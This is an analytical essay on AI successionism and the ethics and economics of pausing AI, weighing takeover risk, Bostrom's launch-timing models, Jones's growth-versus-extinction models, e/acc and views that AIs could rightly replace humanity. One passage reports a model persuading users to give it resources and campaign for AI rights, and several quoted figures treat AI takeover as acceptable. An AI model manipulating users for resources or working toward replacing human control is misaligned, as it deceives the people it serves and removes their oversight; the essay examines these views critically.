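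*AI Successors Worth Creating?* reaches a similar conclusion from the usual accounts of AI disaster. In these accounts, people give a powerful and typically unconscious system a goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never wanted, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. People designed such a system purely as a tool, and there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities anyone would want in a successor.

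An AI might also seize power for decent reasons, such as ending factory farming or freeing other AIs from mistreatment, so a takeover would suggest bad values without proving them. A deliberate handover would not guarantee good values either, because people might choose the AIs that are best at seeming lovable, as Christiano fears.

To illustrate a good successor, Christiano imagines simulating the evolution of life until an intelligent civilization appears, testing whether its members would be generous to strangers in a position like ours, and giving them control only if they pass. This is very different from an AI breaking out of a company's computers. He admits that the method is absurdly impractical, but uses it to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would deserve to inherit the universe. His first choice was for humans to keep control and decide later, but he considered identifying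 good successors a plausible second-best plan in case AIs that do what people want proved too hard to build. He noted that very little work had gone into this question.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, accepts the replacement of humanity much more readily. He told a TechTarget podcast that humanity would probably fade out soon after artificial general intelligence arrives. He doubted people would have much control over this, but thought they might at least arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

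Faggella calls an intelligence a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His main criteria are consciousness and autopoiesis, by which he means the ability to keep remaking itself and developing new powers and new kinds of value. An AI that turned everything into paperclips would fail, however intelligent it was. But a conscious, endlessly inventive civilization could meet both criteria and still be deeply unhappy, so a utilitarian would want to add a requirement about welfare.

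Faggella told a reporter in 2025 that he was, if anything, advocating slower progress to make sure that it was going in the right direction, although his views might suggest that he wants AI as soon as possible. His position is consistent with the model, because a person who expects humanity to be replaced anyway has much to gain from better replacements. Kristian Rönn, a guest in his series on worthy successors, runs a company that works on governing AI hardware, which is one way a government could enforce a slowdown (The Trajectory, *Kristian Rönn*).

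### Whether time would be well spent

The rise of 0.3 in the example is invented, and nobody has measured how much better a pause would make AI successors. The closest evidence comes from Caviola and Saad, who asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), 65 people gave a median rating of 5 and a mean of 5.1, and only eight thought it would be bad. Supporters hoped the time would let people understand consciousness better, design happier minds and build institutions to protect them.

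Respondents also gave reasons why waiting could make things worse. Computing power would accumulate in the meantime, so digital minds might later arrive in enormous numbers before anyone knew how to treat them. People would lose the chance to learn from a few early ones. A ban might lead developers to do research in secret, or to build less human-like systems that are harder to align. In each case *s* could fall during the pause, which would make the additional term in the model negative.

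The value of waiting therefore depends largely on how people use the time. Caviola and Saad's respondents had no clear view on whether protecting humans from AI and protecting AIs from humans would help or hinder each other; their median answer was the exact midpoint of the scale. A pause devoted entirely to controlling AIs might greatly reduce the risk of takeover without making a takeover any less bad if one still happened.

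A pause could also change the humans who would otherwise direct the future. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Such a tyranny could ruin the future even with humans in control, and any AIs it built might inherit its values.

In the example with a 20 percent chance of takeover, humans keep control 80 percent of the time, so a change in the value of the human-directed future matters four times as much as an equal change in *s*. If the pause made that future only 7.5 percent worse, the loss would be 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06, which would cancel the whole gain from better successors.

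Human values could drift even without tyranny. Barnett observes that people who wait for AI will die and leave the decision to a later generation, whose values may be further from their own. For someone who wants present values to shape the future, this is a disadvantage of waiting. But one of his readers replied that present values may be mistaken, and that if people had permanently fixed theirs 200 years ago, we might still have slavery. If present values are mistaken, more time would be an advantage, at least in a society where people remain free to change their minds.

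Nobody knows which way attitudes to AIs would change. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that ten years after the first digital mind, half of the public would support basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30 percent would support civil rights for them. The median respondent also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much welfare was at stake. A longer wait might give sympathy time to spread, but it might also give businesses time to become dependent on AI labour, and people have often been slow to notice suffering they profited from. These changes would probably be small during a ten-year pause like Ana's, but over several decades they could matter more than anything researchers learned about building better AIs.

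## What delay costs people who are alive now

If AI successors would do exactly as well as humans, a ten-year pause makes almost no difference to the value of the far future, so the assessment depends on how the pause affects the roughly eight billion people alive now. Ben opposes the pause because he expects it to cause more deaths among them than it prevents.

This comparison doesn't have to assume anything about the value of AI successors, and on a person-affecting view it doesn't. Someone can oppose a pause because people would die during it, even if they think AI successors would be worthless. Someone who admires AI successors can still support a pause because those successors might kill everyone alive today.

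Bostrom briefly considered this view in 2003. He reasoned that if nobody then alive could expect to benefit from space settlement, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important without overriding everything else. If some people then alive might survive long enough to share in the benefits, speed would matter as well as safety.

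### Counting the deaths

In a discussion of his 2025 essay, Barnett supposed that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that risk. About 63 million people die each year, and the number is expected to reach about 74 million by 2035, so he used an average of 68 million. That makes 680 million deaths over ten years, or 8.3 percent of the present population. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 82 million people on average. On these figures, the pause would lose about eight times as many lives as it would save.

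To break even, a pause must lower the chance that everyone dies by about 0.8 percentage points for every year it lasts (8.3 percent divided by ten). Ana's pause lowers it by half a point a year, so even if every takeover killed everyone, the pause would save 410 million lives on average and lose 680 million. The one-year delay in Gan's scenario lowers the risk of losing control by 67 points, so it would far exceed the break-even point even if such a loss of control killed only one person in ten.

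The reader Barnett was answering accepted the arithmetic but expected a pause to lower the risk by well over one percentage point a year. The two therefore disagreed mainly about how much a pause would reduce the risk, rather than about ethics.

Barnett assumes that AI would prevent all 68 million deaths a year, including those from accidents, violence and old age. (It matters less how soon the cures would follow, since a ten-year pause postpones them by ten years either way.) The break-even point changes a good deal under other assumptions:

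| Assumption | Break-even cut in risk per year of pause | For a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death, and a takeover would kill everyone | 0.8 points | 8.3 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.4 points | 4.1 points |
| AI would prevent every death, but each person saved would gain only 10 years, while a takeover would cost each victim 40 | 0.2 points | 2.1 points |
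| AI would prevent every death, and a takeover would kill half of humanity | 1.7 points | 16.6 points |

At five points, Ana's pause passes only in the second and third cases. Barnett recognises that the third case matters. He treats a death from old age as comparable to a death in war only because he expects AI to make lives much longer.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

Longer lives are central to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may find a better surgeon by waiting but could die in the meantime.

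His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

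(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The general condition allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk afterwards, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching immediately then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

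If superintelligence only extends people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, without making life any better, the cut-off falls to one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, the cut-off would be two thirds.

The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching immediately is as good as never launching. It doesn't show whether a delay would be better than both. A patient with a fatal illness might accept an operation with a 90 percent chance of death if there were no alternative, but prefer to wait a year for one with a 50 percent chance.

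### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by a twentieth every year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 52.5 percent, a relative gain of 5 percent. In the model, 2.5 percent of the population dies during that year, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is 20 percent, the same research raises the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent. That relative gain of 1.25 percent is smaller than the share of people who die, so waiting is not worthwhile.

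His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*),

where *k* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, or −ln(1 − *g*) if it falls by a fraction *g* each year. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
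| 5 percent | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20 percent | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| *Risk at which waiting stops* | *69 percent* | *32 percent* | *19 percent* | *3 percent* |

The best waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. Faster progress makes the risk low enough sooner, while very slow progress means that people die waiting for little reduction in risk. But the risk can still be high after a short wait. If it starts at 50 percent and progress is 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk reaches 32 percent. Life expectancy is then about 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

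The model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 percent risk of death each year, but only about 0.8 percent of people actually die each year, because most deaths come late in life. With the lower figure, a 20 percent risk from AI that falls by a twentieth each year justifies waiting almost nine years, rather than not waiting at all. For waits of several decades, 0.8 percent would be too low, since the people now alive will age. Ana's ten-year pause is too long with either figure, because a 10 percent risk that halves in ten years justifies waiting a few months at most.

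Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of distant centuries. At 3 percent a year, the 8.8-year wait becomes about 15 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to under six years, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom thinks the timing of a delay matters a great deal, because researchers can learn much more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors. His more detailed model adds timing to the analysis. In it, safety research makes moderate progress until a system is ready to deploy. Progress is then very rapid for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, before slowing as the easier problems run out.

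In many versions of this model, the best policy is to reach the ability to build superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on their results, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a delay if it keeps failing.

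This advice falls well short of unconditional acceleration, and it depends on somebody being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But he says that whoever leads now is only a few months ahead. If competition makes a late pause impossible, speeding up now leads to a hasty launch without the safety research that was supposed to justify the speed.

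He does not recommend any particular policy. A recommendation would need to consider the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live, and digital minds with moral status. The paper leaves out both, so it provides no evidence for any value of *s*.

### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones, whom Barnett cites in support of acceleration, asks how much extinction risk economic growth could justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times average annual consumption. The expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gained from growth, so continuing is worthwhile. As people grow richer, the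 value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten times annual consumption.

How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use it for 40 years, which would raise their consumption 55-fold and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (a coefficient of 2 in the usual economic formula, instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not use AI in either case, because the expected loss of life would be worth 12 percent of consumption and the gain would be only 10 percent.

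A second model treats extinction as a single risk taken at the start and allows AI to halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. It gives the highest risk worth taking:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth only | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (coefficient 1.01) | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| Faster (2) | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
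| Faster still (3) | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

At a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9 percent to only 7.1 percent, because wealth can improve a life only so much. The model puts no such limit on the benefit of longer lives. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and a government that expected AI to bring wealth but few cures should be very cautious.

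Jones includes later generations at a discount, so these models are not purely about people now alive. They also compare using AI with not using it. Houlden (2024) extended the analysis to pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. The first results were affected by a programming error. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, some pause is optimal in some cases.

Developers could also reduce the risk by spending more on safety, without waiting. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on a life. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His central estimate, which gives future generations no weight, is that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The average over ten million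 simulations is 8.1 percent, although in a third of them the best amount is zero. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the central estimate to 29.5 percent.

The central estimate is hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The equation appears to compare one year of lost consumption with the protection from ten years of spending. The simpler calculation is still valid, and it supports spending up to about 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years if that would eliminate a 1 percent risk.

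By the same measure, the deaths in one year of a pause amount to a loss of about $83,000 per person, roughly a year's GDP. Effective safety spending would often protect living people much more cheaply. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

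### Medicine without superintelligence

Medicine could keep improving during a pause because researchers could still use weaker or specialised AI, so attributing every death in that period to the pause could overstate its harm. Aguirre expects such systems to provide most of what people want. If they prevented half the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, the break-even point would halve.

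Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Most people could expect to live that long, and the added risk of dying would be smaller than that of a ten-year wait today. He models the pace of safety research in detail but does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and must then be distributed worldwide. The same delays might apply to treatments discovered by a superintelligence.

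Several readers of the paper also asked about cryonics, which means preserving bodies or brains in the hope of reviving people later. If it worked, some deaths during a pause might not be permanent. Bostrom replied that there is at least a somewhat decent chance that current methods are good enough, but that hardly anyone uses them.

### Who takes the risk and who benefits

Individual people differ widely from the average. An 80-year-old man with cancer may have no chance of a long life without superintelligence, so he could reasonably accept almost any risk to get it. Barnett cites US figures from 2019 that give a 25-year-old man about a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45. For him, a pause breaks even if each year of it cuts the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, a quarter of the figure for humanity as a whole.

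Bostrom acknowledges these conflicts and thinks they favour speed for anyone who gives priority to the worst-off, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. One could answer that the interests of the young should count for more because a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, but Bostrom suspects that this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. One study asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, and over two thirds would part with a month or less.

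The benefits might also fail to reach everyone. Suppose superintelligence gave 1,400 years of life to a tenth of humanity and left the rest with the 40 they would have had anyway. The average would be 176 years, so in the simple model launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk of death below 77 percent. Nine people in ten would face up to a 77 percent chance of death and gain nothing if they survived. Anyone who uses the average to justify that risk should explain to them how the benefits would be shared.

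### Children and the survival of humanity

Many people care about their relatives' remaining years as well as their own. Bostrom thinks this concern might cancel out overall. A grandmother might prefer a later, safer launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers.

The wish for humanity to continue, which Barnett's readers had also raised, is harder to cancel out. Critics objected that Bostrom's paper omits it. He replied that the person-affecting stance he was studying is one part of a more plausible moral view, and that he would not endorse it as the whole view.

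Even a modest concern for posterity greatly changes his results, because waiting somewhat past the date that is best for people alive now makes humanity much safer and reduces their life expectancy fairly little. One reader proposed extending the wait until people lose 10 percent of the life expectancy they could otherwise have had. In the case where a 50 percent risk falls by a twentieth each year, that lengthens the wait from 8.8 years to nearly 22 and lowers the risk at launch from 32 percent to about 16.

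### Whether a longer expected life justifies the gamble

Some gambles would raise life expectancy, yet almost nobody would take them. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even with $10,000 added. He accounts for this by giving additional years less weight as lives get longer, using a moderate rate from health economics.

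That adjustment may be too weak. At that rate, a person would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Few people with decades ahead of them would probably take that trade. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of the value of an ordinary remaining life to the value of the longer one. Someone who thought 1,400 more years only twice as good as 40 should accept at most a 50 percent risk, and someone who thought 1,400 years only 25 percent better than 40 should accept at most 20 percent.

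Another reader described two possible launches. In one, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the other, 97 percent of people certainly die and the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The simple model rates them equally, yet the second is an atrocity, and the first seems no better to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it will probably leave none. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it means that using the results to justify a launch requires a further argument. Jones similarly warns that he treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the death of a tenth of the population, and that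 many people would think the chance of extinction worse.

The worst outcome in these models is death, but a takeover could also leave people alive in conditions they would find worse than death, or alive and well. Bostrom mentions the possibility that people survive and do well when he says that the tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence may be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

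### Future humans and future AIs

On a person-affecting view, creating happy people is not a gain, so creating happy AIs is not one either. Under this view, if AIs killed everyone and went on to flourish, their flourishing would not make up for any of the deaths.

Some arguments for acceleration can slip between two standards. Suppose Ben says that extinction would be tolerable because AIs would carry on civilization, and then, when Ana mentions the humans who would never be born, replies that only living people count. He is counting future AIs and leaving out future humans. The table shows what this does to the assessment if each civilization would be equally valuable:

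| Whose interests count | Net loss if AIs kill everyone and then flourish |
|---|---|
| Living people only | Eight billion deaths |
| Living people, future humans and future AIs | Eight billion deaths |
| Living people and future humans | Eight billion deaths and the entire human future |
| Living people and future AIs | Eight billion deaths, minus the entire value of the AI civilization |

On the last line, extinction would be an enormous gain, which shows that something has gone wrong. The third line is the reverse, and people who use it need a reason to think AI successors would lack value.

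Barnett's argument passes this test. He counts both future humans and future AIs, suggests that they might roughly cancel out, and then turns to the people alive now. Counting neither group would also give eight billion deaths, and would do so for any *s*, whereas counting both gives that result only if *s* is almost exactly 1.

The procreation asymmetry complicates the first line of argument. It implies that the prospect of happy AI successors is no reason to speed up AI development, but the prospect of suffering ones is a reason for caution. Someone who holds this view therefore cannot ignore digital minds altogether, as Bostrom's models do, or ignore future humans whose lives would be miserable.

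Many people give full weight to living people and less to future beings. Barnett describes his own ethics as combining attachment to particular living people with impartial concern for everyone else. Such mixed views are consistent if they discount future humans and future AIs equally, or give a reason for treating them differently. A view can also consistently count AI successors only because people alive now want AI descendants, as long as it also counts the wish for human descendants.

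Future lives can still outweigh present ones even if each is given a small weight. On Barnett's assumptions, Ana's pause causes a net loss of 270 million present lives. If the future could hold 10²³ lives and *s* is 0.9, the pause also saves the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁰ future lives. These outweigh the present lives unless each counts for less than about one two-trillionth of a present life.

A mixed view can avoid this by limiting the total weight it gives the future. If everyone who might ever live together counted for as much as the present population, Ana's pause would be worthwhile only if *s* were below about 0.34. If they counted for ten times as much, the threshold would rise to about 0.93.

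## Which acceleration arguments depend on the premise without stating it

Someone who counts only the people alive now can oppose a pause without having any opinion about AI successors. Other arguments for acceleration work only if *s* is fairly high, and the people who make them do not always say so. An argument is of this second kind if its conclusion no longer follows when *s* is 0, meaning that a future run by AI successors is worth nothing.

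### Setting *s* to 0

One argument against a ten-year pause is that patients would die waiting for cures. This doesn't depend on the value of AI successors, since the patients would die even if the successors were worthless. Another argument, that distant galaxies are moving out of reach, does depend on it. On Ord's figures, a ten-year delay loses about 30 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. But Ana's pause also lowers the risk of an AI takeover by five percentage points, which saves a billion galaxies on average if a takeover would waste all of them. The argument could succeed only if the AIs' civilization were worth at least 99.999997 percent as much as a human one.

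An argument that fails the test is missing a premise, but that premise may have nothing to do with successors. Someone who makes the argument may believe that AIs could never take over, or that a pause would not make a takeover less likely. They would have to believe this very strongly, because if the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year pause makes up for the delay by lowering the risk of a takeover by one in 100 million. Some people do believe it that strongly, and it would be unfair to accuse them of welcoming humanity's replacement. The accusation is fairer against someone who accepts that a pause would make a takeover less likely, sees no other great danger in pausing, and still opposes it for the sake of the far future.

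The test also has to leave the author's moral view unchanged. A writer may mention the stars in passing while resting the case on people alive today, and for that case *s* hardly matters. (Advocates of delay can test their own arguments by setting *s* to 1, since many of them leave out the opposite premise.)

The table applies the test to common arguments for speed. Those that stand may still be wrong, but not because of anything about successors.

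| Argument for speed | At *s* = 0 | What the argument depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI will save lives | Stands | Whether a pause would cost more lives than it saved |
| A worse rival would build it first | Stands | How bad the rival is, and how much risk racing adds |
| Developers learn safety by building and using AI | Stands | Whether going faster lowers the risk overall |
| A pause might never end | Stands | How likely that is (more than about 5 percent, for Ana's pause) |
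| Delay wastes galaxies | Fails | A very high *s*, or a pause that prevents almost no takeovers |
| The universe favours greater intelligence | Fails | The same, and a reason to want what the universe favours |
| AIs are our children and should inherit the world | Fails | Reasons to think the AIs' future would be good |

### Racing against a rival

Many people favour speed because they fear that somebody worse will build advanced AI first. This argument doesn't require AI successors to have any value, though it is stronger if they do. Suppose a government believes that racing would make a rival state 20 percentage points less likely to direct the future, and that a future under the rival would be half as good as one under itself. Racing then gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of the value of a good human future. If racing also raises the probability of an AI takeover by *x*, it loses *x*(1 − *s*), where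 *s* is the value of a future under AI successors relative to a good human one. At *s* = 0, racing is worthwhile if it adds less than 10 percentage points of takeover risk, and at *s* = 0.5 the limit rises to 20.

Companies use a similar argument about one another. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticises a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Under this plan, the more careful AI companies race to build very powerful AI well ahead of everyone else, then work on its safety until less careful competitors have almost caught up. The critic considers this functionally the same as the openly nationalistic case for American dominance, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build powerful AI first.

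Neither version relies on a high *s*. Plan C makes most sense to someone who puts *s* at 0, because its purpose is to prevent a takeover. If it lowered that risk by five percentage points, it would gain 0.05 at *s* = 0 and nothing at *s* = 1. There is serious doubt about whether plan C would lower the risk at all, since a company that speeds up may provoke its competitors to do the same.

The argument that developers learn safety by building and using AI also does not depend on the premise. Amodei's claim that a slowdown in 2023 would have given researchers little to study, and Bostrom's advice that developers reach superintelligence quickly and then pause before deploying it, are both about how to lower the risk.

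Other people do not expect successors any time soon. *Contra Scott on SURA* describes those who think AI will be as important as the industrial revolution but will not yet replace everything humans do. They may want the technology to spread quickly because they worry that some countries will miss out, as many outside Europe did in the nineteenth century. They do not forecast an AI takeover, so *s* does not apply to their argument.

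### Andreessen and Mechanize

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023). He reasons that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war (TechRadar, *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*). He also calls it a form of murder to prevent the existence of AI that would have saved people.

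This argument works at any *s*, so it does not depend on AIs being worthy successors. But it counts only the deaths a pause would cause, not those it might prevent. On Barnett's figures, a pause prevents more deaths than it causes if each year of it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.8 percentage points. Someone who expected a reduction that large could accuse Andreessen of murder on the same grounds. His conclusion therefore depends on the risk being low or a pause being ineffective.

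Other passages in the manifesto suggest that Andreessen does not have AI replacing humans in mind. One, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), is about what medicine could achieve with "joined human and machine intelligence". The stated theme of Horowitz and Andreessen's *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (2023), in which the two business partners discuss the manifesto, is how technology can improve human life.

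Kulveit nevertheless lists the manifesto among the raw materials of successionism. In the relevant passage, Andreessen writes that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", and calls them conquerors. Kulveit connects the passage with Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, and with the celebration of the strong replacing the weak. Andreessen's conquerors are human, however, though the resemblance in tone may be real.

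Barnett founded the company Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil to help automate work. In their essay "The future of AI is already written", they claim that "The only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to begin it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes this as an example of a story in which humanity is destined to become obsolete. But the claim does not require successors to have any value. If automation is coming anyway, hastening it brings its benefits sooner to people alive now.

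The word "only" is the weak point in the claim. Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, developers who take longer may be able to reduce the risk of takeover, say from 10 percent to 5 percent. Barnett openly discusses the value of AI civilizations in his own essays, but that is no reason to attribute the premise to a joint essay whose argument does not need it.

### The founding notes of effective accelerationism

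Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes under the name Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from thermodynamics:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and help the arrangement to persist and copy itself. The notes take this idea, called dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England.
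2. The universe therefore favours whatever captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Life, evolution and intelligence are all examples.
3. States, companies and markets are larger organisms of the same kind, and free competition adapts them better than central control does.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help to bring about ever larger and smarter civilizations.

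The notes say that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that intelligence must move into non-biological materials to reach the stars. They compare the insistence on human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of everything. These passages state plainly that replacement would be acceptable, so readers don't need a test to find that premise.

At *s* = 0 the fourth step fails, because unconscious machines could capture the energy of a galaxy without benefiting anyone. The notes reply, without giving evidence, that conscious intelligences would outcompete "zombie" ones and that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain threshold. Even if both claims are true, competition might favour conscious beings that suffer, which would make *s* negative.

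The thermodynamics doesn't fill this gap, because a tendency in nature is no reason to want its results. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body nourish younger living things. Stars turn far more free energy into entropy than human civilization does, but nobody concludes that we should make more stars.

Other parts of the notes don't depend on the premise. They argue that regulators rely on simple models of a complicated, changing economy, and that attempts to control it suppress the variety it needs to adapt. If that is right, a pause could fail or do harm even if AI successors were worthless. An earlier list of e/acc principles, which Know Your Meme reproduces, also says that stalling has its own risks, because advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life. Ana would have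 to take this claim about existential risk seriously.

The same list comes closer than the notes to relying on the premise without stating it. Its goal is to make a technological singularity more likely so that "emergent consciousness" can flourish, but it leaves out whether humans would be among the conscious beings and why the others would do well. Someone who thought an AI takeover was practically impossible could also have written it. Many people who adopt the e/acc label simply like new technology, expect it to lengthen lives and regard rogue AI as science fiction.

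### AIs as children

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, compares AIs to children. In a remark that Kulveit quotes, he says "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled", and he expects AIs to grow into their own beings as children do. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier called future machines "mind children". The economist Robin Hanson also describes AIs as humanity's descendants, and thinks much of the fear of them is the fear people have always had that the future will have different values.

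These writers' case depends partly on the value of successors. Few parents would be glad to leave the universe to children who went on to create nothing worthwhile, so the comparison to children does not support their case at *s* = 0. Hanson has a separate argument that does not depend on *s*. He doubts that a single AI could suddenly outgrow all others and seize control, which is a reason to think takeover unlikely regardless of its value.

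The comparison with children gives little support for acceleration. Parents who love their children don't usually want them to inherit sooner, and they spend about twenty years bringing them up. In the model, if *s* is exactly 1, a ten-year pause loses only a hundred-millionth of the future. With a 10 percent chance of takeover, the pause would gain ten times that much if it made the successors' future better by just one part in a million. Favouring haste for the far future's sake therefore requires believing both that AIs would be good heirs and that more time would do almost nothing to make them better ones.

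### Why people might want to believe it

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit tries to explain why successionism spreads and sets aside whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, and almost nobody wants to be the villain. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete and find the thought of extinction unbearable. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves these feelings, because it makes the builder a hero and the outcome progress. Kulveit expects the belief to appeal most to people closest to the technology.

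He acknowledges that other beliefs offer the same relief, such as the belief that the risk is small or that good people ought to build AI before bad people do. He considers successionism a less common response. His evidence is quotations, which show that people express these ideas but not why they hold them.

One reader objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about beliefs in doom. The objection is partly right, because a belief can be true even when people have strong reasons to want it to be, as when a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless.

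Kulveit's explanation affects how much weight to give other people's agreement. If AI researchers would drift towards successionism whether or not it was true, then the number who accept it is no evidence about *s*. Ordinarily one might defer to the people who know AI systems best, but on this question they also have a strong motive to accept successionism.

He also gives direct counterarguments in an appendix. One is that ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, persuaded some users to give it resources and campaign for AI rights, though it had made no obvious progress in moral philosophy. An AI's skill at arguing for its own worth is therefore poor evidence of that worth. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, which is a reason not to impose replacement on them even if *s* is high.

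### How widespread the view is

Sigal Samuel attended a symposium on "worthy successors" that Daniel Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US AI policy. A researcher at a major AI company told her that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Samuel concludes that this view is becoming highly influential and is not fringe.

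Her report shows that some people inside the companies hold the view, but not how many do or whether it affects what they build. People who attended did not necessarily agree with it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him, which suggests the view is still unusual.

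Samuel also objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This gives people a reason to care about their own survival, but it does not show that an AI civilization would be worthless, since the lives of conscious AIs could be valuable to those AIs.

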